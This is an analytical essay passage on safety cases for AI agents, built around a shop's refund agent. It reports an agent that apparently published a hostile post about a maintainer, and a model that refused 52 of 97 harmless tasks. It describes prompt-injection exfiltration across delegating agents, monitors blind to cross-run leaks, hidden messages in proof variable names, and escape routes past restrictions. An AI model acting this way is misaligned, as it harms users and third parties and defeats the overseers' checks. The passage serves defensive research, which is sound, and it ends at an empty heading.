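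The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night, which Shambaugh takes as good evidence of autonomous operation. But nobody has verified the operator's account, and the public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub.

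The permissions relevant to a safety case were the same in every scenario that involves an agent. If the operator's account is accurate, the sandbox protected the operator's personal data and the agent published only where it was supposed to. These limits did not protect Shambaugh, because the damage depended on what other people believed. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. This is an informal count by the person the post attacked, but it shows that the post persuaded some readers.

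The agent's configuration file contained instructions to treat people decently and not to leak private information. It also contained an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down". Nothing outside the model enforced any of these instructions.

A defender of static bounds could fairly argue that the blog didn't have to be public. The operator wanted a blog so they could follow the agent's work without getting messages from it, and a private page would have done that just as well. The agent could then have written the same post without publishing it. It could still have left hostile comments on GitHub, though, since contributing to other people's projects usually involves talking to them.

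### Fixed recipients and templates

The gateway can restrict who receives an email by looking up the address on the order itself and sending only to that address. This helps most against leaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that where email is permitted, an attacker's planted instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. With a fixed recipient, the data can't go directly to the attacker unless the attacker is the customer. But the customer can still receive false statements and bad advice.

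Templates restrict the content as well. If the gateway sends the refund template only after the payment provider confirms a refund, and copies the amount from the provider's record, the agent can't announce a refund that never happened. It can still choose the wrong template, such as a rejection for a customer with a valid claim, but a reviewer can list these mistakes in advance.

An agent limited to templates can't answer unexpected questions. If a customer asks whether a warm charger is safe, an employee has to reply, and the shop may have deployed the agent to avoid that work. Adding a field for "other comments" would solve this problem but make the template as hard to review as a free-form email.

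### Labels that follow the data

A shop that wants free-form replies can still control which data goes into them. The usual method is information-flow control, which the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces to work by Denning in 1976. Every piece of data has a label, and the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label at or above both and a highest label at or below both. Data may move only to a place with the same label or a higher one.

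In the shop, public information has the lowest label. Alice's orders and Ben's orders have separate labels above it, and neither is above the other. If the agent writes a summary using both customers' orders, the summary gets the label {Alice, Ben}, which is above both customers' labels. The gateway then blocks any attempt to send it to either customer.

*SPA* (2026) gives each value two labels, c for how secret it is and i for how trustworthy it is. When the agent combines two values, the result has the label:

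(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

When an agent combines data from two sources, the result is at least as secret as each source and no more trustworthy than either. For example, if the agent calculates a refund from the shop's price list and a customer's email, the refund amount is untrusted because the email is untrusted.

Because the labels depend on what the agent has read, this check is a runtime control.

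Labels tend to spread. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the agent's whole working memory counts as private once the agent reads one private record. If the refund agent served Alice and then Ben in one session, it could soon write to neither of them. The shop can avoid this by starting a new session for each customer, with access only to that customer's orders. *GIF* (2026) instead estimates how much each earlier piece of text influenced the output, then has a language model decide whether to allow the output. This can let more harmless messages through, but the decision again depends on a model's judgment.

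Labels also don't track truth. The agent could defame a courier using nothing but public information.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines labels with a way of keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle a refund request like this:

1. A privileged model reads the shop's instructions and the tool descriptions, but not the customer's email. It writes a short program: read the email, find out whether the item arrived broken, and if so, send a refund and a reply.
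2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the values the program needs, such as "broken: yes".
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the shop's policies before each tool call.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and the program has no step that sends the list.

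Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates to several others. They adapted AgentDojo for this purpose and ran 949 attacks per model on each setup. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
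| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune in general, since adaptive attackers in larger tests have broken every frontier model tried.

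When CaMeL was applied to each agent individually, every successful attack exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then included a summary of it in a request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email. The extended version of CaMeL passes instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

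CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Extending it across agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

CaMeL's guarantee covers which steps the agent can take. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs, and Nikolaou and colleagues say that a planted instruction can still change a value. CaMeL relies on its policies to catch harmful values, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any policies, so their results don't show how well the policies work.

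Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. One of their rules is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. A program that copies the refund amount from the customer's email would fail this check, and one that takes it from the order record could pass. The method may reject some safe programs, because its simplified version of loops includes paths the program would never take.

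Neither check would stop a customer from lying about a broken lamp. The reply to the customer is also hard to protect, because a useful answer has to depend on the customer's email. With suitable policies, CaMeL can keep other customers' data out of the reply and ensure the reply goes to the right person, but it can't ensure the reply is true.

### Someone has to read the text

A person or a model has to read free-form text to judge whether it is true, fair or safe to follow. Li and Zhao's argument for least privilege doesn't cover this task, because they class defamation and leaked secrets as content harm and leave them to moderation and training. They also treat content harm as depending on the text alone, which seems too simple. A bank balance is a leak only if it goes to the wrong person, and "your refund is on its way" is false only if the shop hasn't sent the refund. The person or model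 checking the email therefore needs the shop's records too.

Human readers miss errors even when checking would be easy. Ars Technica later admitted that its article about the matplotlib post attributed quotes to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Anyone who compared the article with his blog could have found the error.

Models can be too suspicious or too trusting. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. When a model reads a message to check it, it may follow instructions hidden inside.

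Even a fairly accurate reader raises many false alarms when harmful emails are rare. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 emails a day, ten of them harmful, and the reader catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The reader flags about 59 emails, nine of them harmful, and misses one harmful email. An employee can probably check 59 emails a day. Whether the shop can accept one missed email a day depends on whether that email gives a wrong delivery date or tells a customer to keep using a dangerous charger.

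### Trying this on the refund agent

The shop can test the agent's emails with made-up customers:

- Put a unique phrase in Ben's order notes, then write to the agent as Alice and try to obtain it. The phrase should never appear in a reply to Alice. This won't detect a leak that becomes visible only across several runs.
- Hide an instruction in a complaint, such as a request to add a link to every reply. The link should not appear.
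- Ask questions to which the shop knows the answers, such as how long customers have to return an item, and count the false replies.
- Report that a charger is overheating. The agent should pass the case to an employee and give only safety advice that the shop has approved.

If a reviewer reads 300 replies and finds none harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At 1,000 emails a day, that would be about ten harmful emails daily. The estimate also assumes that the test messages resemble real ones, but a customer trying to manipulate the agent will choose messages that the shop didn't think of.

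## Test for harm from combined and cumulative effects

Suppose the shop adds a second agent that updates the card details on customers' accounts. This card agent can't send money, and the refund agent can't edit accounts, so a reviewer who checks them separately could pass both.

Whether the two agents are safe together depends on how the refund tool finds "the card used for payment". If the tool gets the card from the payment provider's record of the charge, editing the customer's account doesn't change where the refund goes. But if the tool reads the card from the customer's account, an attacker can get the card agent to replace Alice's card with the attacker's own, then ask the refund agent to refund Alice's order. The attacker gets the money even though both agents stay within their permissions.

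### The smallest unsafe combination

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking agents one at a time can't rule out this kind of failure in general. The proof uses a set of capabilities and a list of rules about what those capabilities make possible together. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that someone with the capabilities in A can eventually do. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

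The smallest example needs three capabilities and one rule. For the shop, they could be:

- u₁: change the card on an account.
- u₂: send a refund to the card on an account.
- f: send the shop's money to any card the attacker chooses, which is forbidden.
- The rule {u₁, u₂} → {f}: anyone with both u₁ and u₂ also has f.

The card agent has only u₁ and the refund agent has only u₂. Each is safe alone, because cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}. Together they have cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which includes the forbidden result f.

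The failure requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, anything that two agents could reach together could be reached by one of them alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough.

The model makes three assumptions that matter in practice:

- Agents pool their capabilities. The shop's two agents don't need to communicate for this to happen, because an attacker can write to each of them.
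- Capabilities last forever. If the card agent can edit an account only while the customer is logged in, the model may report a danger that rarely arises.
- Someone has written down all the rules. A reviewer who doesn't know where the refund tool looks up the card would leave out the one rule that matters.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades, and presents the paper's contribution as a precise treatment for AI agents. But Spera goes too far in saying that better component design cannot fix the failure, because the shop can fix it by making the refund tool use the payment provider's record, which removes the rule.

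The theorem is an argument against reviewing agents separately, but not against static bounds. Before launch, a reviewer can pool all the agents' permissions and compute their closure, which takes time proportional to the size of the model. Checking every pair of agents isn't enough, because a rule may need three capabilities, each held by a different agent.

Spera instead proposes listing every minimal unsafe combination in advance, and states that deciding whether a given set is one of them is coNP-complete, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's own fast algorithm can check whether the set is unsafe, then whether it is still unsafe with each member removed in turn. Listing all the minimal combinations can still take a long time because there may be exponentially many.

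Rules with several preconditions seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use tasks from two public benchmarks. That figure doesn't measure harm, since most such rules are benign, such as needing both a flight and a hotel to issue an itinerary. An automated rule identified many of the dependencies, and a planned replication on two other benchmarks had no results yet.

### Effects that build up across sessions

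Small disclosures can also add up over time. Suppose the shop's telephone staff identify callers by the last four digits of their card, their postcode and the date of their last order. The refund agent might reasonably mention any one of these in an email. Someone posing as Alice could get one on Monday, another on Wednesday and the third on Friday, then pass the telephone check.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this a cumulative violation, because a checker can recognize it only by relating an action to earlier events. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, can be seen in the call itself. Highlighting the recipient helps a human approver catch local violations but not cumulative ones.

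A monitor therefore needs memory. *NEXUS* (2026) compared a monitor with and without it on a benchmark of 120 multi-turn sessions. In one session, an agent read a sensitive file, summarized it and sent the contents to an outside address. The monitor missed every critical turn without memory and caught them all with it. But it had a rule for exactly this pattern, so the result doesn't show how it would handle patterns nobody anticipated.

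Remembering what an agent read may not be enough either. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reads a document that partners may see, then a confidential quarterly report. The user asks it to send a partner a summary of both. The agent has both texts in its context, but neither includes information about who may receive it.

When the parts are in different sessions, the monitor also has to connect them. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that a running total is useful only if the system assigns each event to the right person or account. If the fake Alice used three email addresses, a count per address would show one harmless disclosure for each.

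An attacker can also split the work between agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an orchestrating agent that gives each part of a harmful request to a different sub-agent. A monitor that checks each sub-agent's actions separately can miss the combined harm, just as one that reads each message separately can. The agents don't have to be malicious. In an example from *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), one agent reads sensitive data and a later one copies related values into another application.

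### When no single run is at fault

Some leaks are invisible even to a monitor that remembers everything about a run. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe an assistant that has to find a time for a team meeting. It may reveal which slots in its user's calendar are free, but what it offers must not depend on why the other slots are busy. Consider two runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
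|---|---|---|
| Free slots | The same in both runs, including 10 and 11 | The same in both runs, including 10 and 11 |
| Why another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

In both runs the assistant offers a free slot without mentioning the interview. But a colleague who has noticed the pattern can infer from an offer of slot 11 that an interview is taking place.

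Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a condition on every pair of runs t and t′:

low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

The ordinary input, including the stated purpose, is low(t), and the private context is hi(t). D selects the part of that context the agent may use for that purpose, in this case whether each slot is free. The agent's disclosure is obs(t), and α keeps the parts that matter, such as which slot the agent offered. If two runs have the same input and the same permitted context, their disclosures must match, and the two runs in the table break this rule.

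Breaking this rule takes two runs, because a single run compared with itself has the same input and the same disclosure. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore flags nothing and misses all of these leaks, however capable it is. For example, an assistant that always offers slot 11 would also produce run 2, but it would leak nothing.

The proof depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. If the assistant's working notes for run 2 contained "interview, so offer 11", a reviewer who read them would have good reason to stop the message. Under the theorem, stopping it would still count as a false alarm because the run complies on its own. A monitor that accepts some false alarms may still be useful, and Pandey and colleagues list this as one of three options for detection, along with testing the agent offline with different private contexts and comparing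 runs while the agent is in use.

Comparing two runs isn't enough if the assistant picks a free slot at random, because it may offer different slots even when nothing leaks. The tester then has to run each situation many times and compare how often the assistant offers each slot, which gives statistical evidence instead of proof.

Prevention can be simpler than detection. If the assistant receives only a list of free and busy slots, its offers can't depend on why a slot is busy. This static bound on what the agent can read works where a monitor that checks one run at a time fails. But the assistant also can't use that information to help its user, for example by suggesting that an unimportant meeting could move.

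### Tests of the monitors and the agents

Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to act as monitors in ten versions of the scheduling example, three times each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked a leaking run. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 leaking runs, but also in 1 of 30 harmless ones. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time.

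When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The theorem predicts this, since no model could compare runs it hadn't seen. But the results include no harmless pairs, so they don't show how many false alarms such a check would raise.

A separate experiment tested a failure that a monitor of single runs can catch. An agent running on Qwen3-30B had a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable, but together they could exceed what the user had consented to. There were 60 runs with each guard:

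| Guard | Runs with a consent failure |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the stated purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Tracks total disclosure and blocks any excess | 0 of 60 |

The difference between the first two results could easily be due to chance. The guard that tracked the total prevented the failures without blocking any of 120 harmless control runs, but a failure was defined as exceeding the same limit the guard enforced. A second model, Gemma-4, never went beyond what the user had consented to, even without a guard.

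Pandey and colleagues also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every class of failure they tested. It ignored a planted instruction to forward data in all 10 runs, stayed within a narrow consent in another 10, and leaked nothing in 80 runs of the scheduling task. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% for each of the first two tests and 3.7% for the third. An early analysis appeared to show a leak because the software counted a difference in wording, although the assistant had offered the same slots in both situations.

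The audit is good news about one model, but it doesn't support the argument for static bounds, because the model's own behavior prevented the leak.

### Mapping which agents can affect each other

A company with dozens of agents needs some way to find the combinations worth checking. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow from one agent to another represents possible influence. Two agents can be linked in two ways:

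- Through a shared resource. If the card agent can write to an account that the refund agent can read, the arrow runs from the card agent to the refund agent.
- Through a channel. If two agents can send each other messages, the link runs both ways, because even a reply to a request can contain instructions.

The graph includes a link only if its "influence potential" reaches a threshold the company chooses. The company's resources are arranged as a tree, and the potential is the largest distance between the two agents' relevant resources. The distance between two different resources is 2^−(2d+1) times a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, where d is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. In Parisel's example, the distance is about 0.219 between a finance resource and an engineering resource, and about 0.014 between two resources in the same finance team.

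An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself, plus everything the agents it can reach through the arrows can do. A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans too great a distance, someone has approved every arrow, and no prohibited combination exists, such as an agent that can influence the agent that approves its requests.

Parisel claims only that the graph measures exposure. A shared resource shows that one agent's output can reach another, but not that the second agent will act on it. On a longer path, the first agent may write to one file and the second to a different one, so nothing necessarily passes from the first agent to the third. The model also leaves out time, the order of actions and conditional approvals. The paper illustrates the method with an invented company and doesn't test it on real agents.

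The graph can also miss dangerous combinations. The shop's account records and refund records probably belong to the same team, so the distance between them would be small. With the threshold in Parisel's example, about 0.219, the graph would leave out the arrow from the card agent to the refund agent. The shop should set the threshold to zero, which is practical with only two agents. Even then, if two agents share no resource or channel, the graph has no arrow to show that an attacker could get Alice's postcode from one and her card digits from the other.

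### Separation of duty

Separation of duty, sometimes called the two-man rule, guards against dangerous combinations of actions by requiring different people to perform different steps of a sensitive task. Banks and armies used it long before computers. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, use an example from earlier work by Clark and Wilson. Buying goods involves placing an order, checking the invoice against the order, checking that the goods have arrived, and authorizing payment. A company may let one person do several of these steps, but the person who places an order must not authorize payment for it.

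There are two ways to enforce this. In the static version, nobody has both permissions. In the dynamic version, anyone can do either step, but not both for the same order, so the system must record who did what.

The static version needs no record as long as permissions never change. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, and the company then replaces his permission to order with permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. To prevent this, the company must either keep a record of his order or clear his open orders before changing his role.

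Ordinary role-based permissions, which give each user a role and each role a list of allowed actions, can't express the dynamic version. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr show that the standard model has no way to state a separation rule for individual items such as orders, and they add a history of past actions to it.

The shop already divides the two permissions between two agents, but this gives no protection because neither agent checks the other's work. In the purchasing example, the person who pays relies on someone else to compare the invoice with the order first. The refund agent accepts whatever card is on the account.

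A second agent that does check may also be less independent than a second person. Requiring two people is meant to prevent a single deception from being enough, but two agents running on the same model may both accept the same forged email, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's tests suggest. An employee or a fixed program would be a better second party for a large refund.

### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a rule for analysts who advise companies that may be competitors. The rule groups competing companies, and each analyst may see the private data of only one company in each group.

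Suppose the system has files on one bank and two oil companies, A and B. A new analyst may open any of the three. If she opens A's file, she may still open the bank's but not B's. If she had started with B's, the system would block A's. Two analysts with the same job can therefore get different responses to the same request, depending on which files they have already opened. Brewer and Nash record the files each user has opened in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file.

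Information can also cross the wall indirectly. An analyst can read A's file and copy part of it into the bank's file, where a colleague who works on B can read it. A second rule prevents this by blocking an analyst from writing to one company's file while they can read another company's private data.

A company could avoid keeping a record of which files each analyst has opened by assigning each analyst a fixed set of clients. Brewer and Nash show that this works, but the analysts can no longer choose their clients. It also fails when someone falls ill and a colleague has to take over, because the manager needs to know which competing files the colleague has already opened before letting them open the new one.

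A software supplier that runs one agent for several competing shops would have the same problem. Starting a new session for each shop helps only if the agent's saved notes don't carry over.

### Limiting the length of autonomous action

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a much broader limit. An agent could take at most T actions in a row before a human had to become involved. Regulators would allow T actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. For several agents working together, the limit would apply to the total size of a graph of their actions.

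The proposal is about catastrophic risks, including human extinction. Osogami argues that developers can screen out actions that are dangerous on their own, but nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe. Actions are also easy to count, whereas nobody knows in advance which features of the world would show that a catastrophe is near. The limit would also force developers to list what an agent can do and to increase its autonomy gradually.

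There are several objections:

- Length is a poor measure of danger. The attack on Alice's refund takes two actions, while an agent could read a thousand orders without doing any harm. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct proxy for risk, but argues that longer sequences make more harmful outcomes possible.
- The step from T − 1 to T assumes what it needs to show. A sequence counts as very low risk only if every sequence one step longer is also acceptable. Changing a card fails this test because the refund comes next, but a trial that stopped after the card change would find nothing wrong.
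- Nobody could test all the sequences. With ten possible actions, there are already 10 billion sequences of length ten.
- The count depends on what counts as an action. An agent that runs a script may do a thousand things in one call. Under the proposal, developers would define the unit themselves, subject to review.
- The human check may be weak. If people approve requests out of habit, as many do in the surveys described earlier, the agent can continue with little real supervision.
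- Agents can combine their effects by chance, without a common controller to count their actions. Osogami says there is currently no solution to this.

Osogami presents the limit as a starting point for research. It could be a useful backstop for a shop whose agent runs all weekend, but the shop would still need to check which permissions are dangerous together. The limit is also a runtime control. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions, but a counter outside the agent would be safer.

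### The refund agent and the card agent

The shop's reviewer should start with the results the shop wants to prevent, such as a refund to a card that doesn't belong to the customer, then pool both agents' permissions and look for a way to reach each result. The reviewer should try the refund case on a test account by changing the card through one agent and requesting a refund on an old order through the other.

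If the refund goes to the new card, the worst-case exposure is still $10 million. But the money could now go to an attacker instead of to customers, so criminals have more reason to try and the shop has less chance of recovering it. The shop could respond in several ways:

| Change | Needs a record of past actions? | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Send refunds only to the card that the provider charged | Only the provider's payment record | An employee has to help customers who have closed that card |
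| Let the card agent edit only the account of the customer who is logged in | No, if the login system supplies the identity | An attacker who has stolen a password can still do it |
| Hold refunds for seven days after a card change | Yes | Honest customers wait, and some victims won't notice within a week |

The first change is the best because it removes the dangerous combination. It also leaves the permission rules simple enough to review by reading them.

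The reviewer should also test for gradual leaks. They could write to the agents as Alice from several addresses over several days, asking for one detail each time, and then see whether the combined answers are enough to pass the telephone check. The simplest remedy is to stop using those details to identify callers, which requires no change to the agents.

Another test compares replies to find leaks that no single reply would show. Suppose some accounts have a private note that the shop suspects fraud, and the agent must not reveal it. The reviewer can send the same complaint 50 times from an account with the note and 50 times from an otherwise identical account without it. If the agent asks for a photo of the damage much more often when the note is there, customers can work out that they are under suspicion, even if every reply is polite and accurate. If the agent doesn't need the note,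 the shop should remove its access.

The shop has to repeat the pooled check whenever it adds an agent or changes a tool. If it adds an agent that can change the email address on an account, the refund agent's replies could go to an attacker, even though the refund agent's permissions haven't changed.

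## When static bounds are enough

Fixed permissions make a complete safety case if the worst that an agent could do with them is acceptable. The refund agent fails this test, since it can refund $10 million, send false emails and, alongside the card agent, pay an attacker. An agent passes if it meets six conditions, which together keep the harm from every possible sequence of actions within a known limit:

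1. A monitor outside the agent enforces the bounds, and no permitted action can widen them.
2. The reviewer knows every effect that the permitted actions can have.
3. No free-form output reaches people or systems that would act on it unchecked.
4. Something that the agent can't refill limits the total harm.
5. No order, timing or combination of permitted actions pushes the harm above that limit.
6. The environment stays within what the reviewer analyzed.

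The principal still has to decide whether the limit is acceptable. The conditions also don't cover harm from inaction, so the agent's work has to be able to wait, or somebody else has to be ready to do it.

### Isolated programs, weak robots and prepaid agents

A program easily meets most of the conditions if it has no network access and the computer deletes its output. Such a program is useless, though, because in practice people want the output. A mechanical check can sometimes make the output safe to use. For example, if the program sorts a list of orders, a few lines of code can confirm that the result is in order and has the same entries as the original.

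Enforcement is the hardest condition to establish here, because isolation can be missing without anyone noticing, as in Anthropic's incidents. Output can also get out through people, such as an engineer who reads the program's unchecked, free-form error messages after a crash.

A robot arm with a motor too weak to injure anyone is what machinery standards call inherently safe design, and it needs no software to limit its force. The hardest condition to meet is that the environment stays the same. The designer may have assumed a soft gripper and an empty table. If someone later fits a blade or leaves a pan of hot oil within reach, the same weak push can cause a serious injury.

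An agent with a prepaid balance can't spend more than the balance, but a $2,000 balance can pay for more than $2,000 of harm. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical game-playing AI that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. For an agent that can buy anything, the hardest condition to meet is knowing what effects its purchases could have. Limiting the agent to a few suppliers and products makes this much easier, and the main difficulty becomes making sure no one refills the balance without thinking.

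### Proof generators

An AI that writes mathematical proofs can come close to meeting all six conditions and still do valuable work, because a program can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check.

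The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Their statement gives four reasons for confidence:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
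- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The check on the statement matters because a valid proof can prove the wrong thing. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

The hardest condition to establish is enforcement, which here means that the checker accepts only valid proofs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof (Lean, 2026). The bug allowed a malicious file to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Nanoda, an outside checker, did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes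 the Lean bug to a mistake in the code, not in Lean's underlying theory, and says the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few such bugs in Lean for many years, until AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. He has not seen an agent try to exploit one without being told to. In response to the bugs, he wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough for people to analyze completely, and a checker of this kind comes close to that standard.

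The computer that builds the proof also needs isolation, because Lean files can contain programs that run during the build. A proof checker checks only the proof, not what those programs do to the machine.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes using an untrusted AI in a similar way, by asking it only questions that can be stated precisely in mathematics. The proposal relies on interactive proofs, in which a checker asks the AI a series of questions and is very likely to detect a false claim. In principle, this works for every problem in the class PSPACE, including whether a right can leak in a permission table of fixed size.

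An AI that can choose between correct answers still has some influence. Two valid proofs of the same theorem can use different variable names, and the AI could use those names to send a message to a reader. The strictest design deletes the proof and keeps only the checker's result, valid or invalid, but mathematicians would then lose most of what they hoped to learn from the proof.

### A refund agent that meets the conditions

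A mathematical check can't decide whether a customer deserves a refund, so the shop has to limit the cost of wrong decisions instead. It could redesign the agent as follows:

- Refunds come from a separate account that holds $2,000. The provider rejects any refund that the account can't cover, and neither the agent nor an automatic transfer can add money.
- Refunds go only to the card that the provider originally charged, with the same limit of $50 per order.
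- The agent has access to one order at a time. When a customer asks for a refund, a program outside the agent starts a new session for that order.
- The agent can send two fixed emails, each once per order. One confirms a refund and the other says that an employee will reply. The gateway fills in the details from the shop's and provider's records, and sends the confirmation only after the provider reports a refund.
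- The mail account holds 500 prepaid emails, and the agent can't add more.

At worst, the agent sends $2,000 to customers who deserved nothing and sends 500 unwanted emails, with no more than two about any order. It then has no money or emails left to send, so customers who deserve a refund have to wait for an employee. The shop therefore needs an alert for overdue requests.

The agent could still refund a lamp before the customer returns it, act on a stale approval or accept a forged complaint. But every such mistake draws on the same $2,000, so the reviewer doesn't need to predict which mistakes the agent will make.

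The provider's check against the balance is still a runtime control, but the total amount the agent can refund is fixed, so nobody has to notice a problem and stop the agent in time. The shop mainly needs evidence that the provider refuses refunds once the account is empty, including when several requests arrive together.

The shop gives up a lot of usefulness in return. If customers are owed $3,000 in refunds each day, the balance lasts 16 hours. The agent can't answer questions, such as whether a warm charger is safe. Because it can access only one order at a time, it also can't notice that three customers have reported the same overheating charger, or that one customer claims a broken item every week. Employees have to do this work.

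### Refilling the balance

An empty account is inconvenient, so somebody will probably want to refill it automatically. The worst case then becomes:

E = B × (k + 1)

When a refund account is refilled, the possible loss depends on its balance and the number of refills before someone stops the misuse. If a script restores the balance to $2,000 every morning, a faulty agent could lose $730,000 in a year. If the script adds money whenever the account runs low, the balance no longer limits the loss, which then depends on how many refunds the agent can send before someone intervenes.

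This risk is greater if the provider holds refunds as pending when the balance is too low, as Stripe does. A faulty agent could then leave 1,000 undeserved refunds pending, and later refills of the balance would pay out up to $50,000, even if the shop had already switched the agent off. The redesign therefore requires the provider to reject these refunds instead of holding them.

An employee could instead review the recent refunds before each refill. If the review reliably catches misuse, an agent that behaves well through 20 refills and then starts sending undeserved refunds can take only $2,000. But a review may miss one undeserved $50 refund a day, which adds up to $18,250 a year. The employee may also stop reading carefully, as many developers do with permission requests. The safety case then depends on the review, which is a runtime control, so it needs evidence of how well the review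 works.

### Bounds that hold whatever the agent intends

Without refills, the $2,000 limit holds even if the agent is deliberately working against the shop, which is the best argument for relying on such bounds.

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith separates efforts to give an AI safe motivations from efforts to restrict what it can do. Restrictions include oversight, which he compares to a prison's guards, and fixed barriers, which he compares to its bars. He recommends working on both motivations and restrictions as fully as possible. If the restrictions succeed, safety is "robust even to arbitrarily adversarial AI motivations", and if they fail, good motivations may still prevent harm.

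He expects restrictions to become less dependable as AI improves, mainly because of what he calls superhuman strategies. These are plans for gaining power that humans couldn't have devised, or couldn't recognize as harmful while an AI was carrying them out. People can't deliberately block a plan they haven't thought of, and a human monitor won't stop one that looks harmless.

Carlsmith thinks fixed barriers are harder to get right than active monitoring. A monitor only has to recognize a harmful action when it happens, while the designer of a barrier has to find and block every route in advance. But checking every action may cost too much, and a check may come too late. Checking a random 10% of actions would miss all three steps of a three-step attack about 73% of the time.

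A skilled team can look for gaps by attacking the system. Carlsmith suggests that if an escape would take five steps, the team can try each step separately, so that no success leads to a real escape. Even a team as capable as the AI may miss a route that the AI would find.

Carlsmith concludes that restricting an AI's options is most promising for early, weaker systems. He is very skeptical of any plan that depends on fully restricting a superintelligence without help from trusted superhuman AIs. Partial success can still help, because an AI has less reason to attempt something that will probably fail. But he thinks developers should rely heavily on restrictions only temporarily, while they learn to control AIs' motivations.

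### Why stronger agents weaken the case

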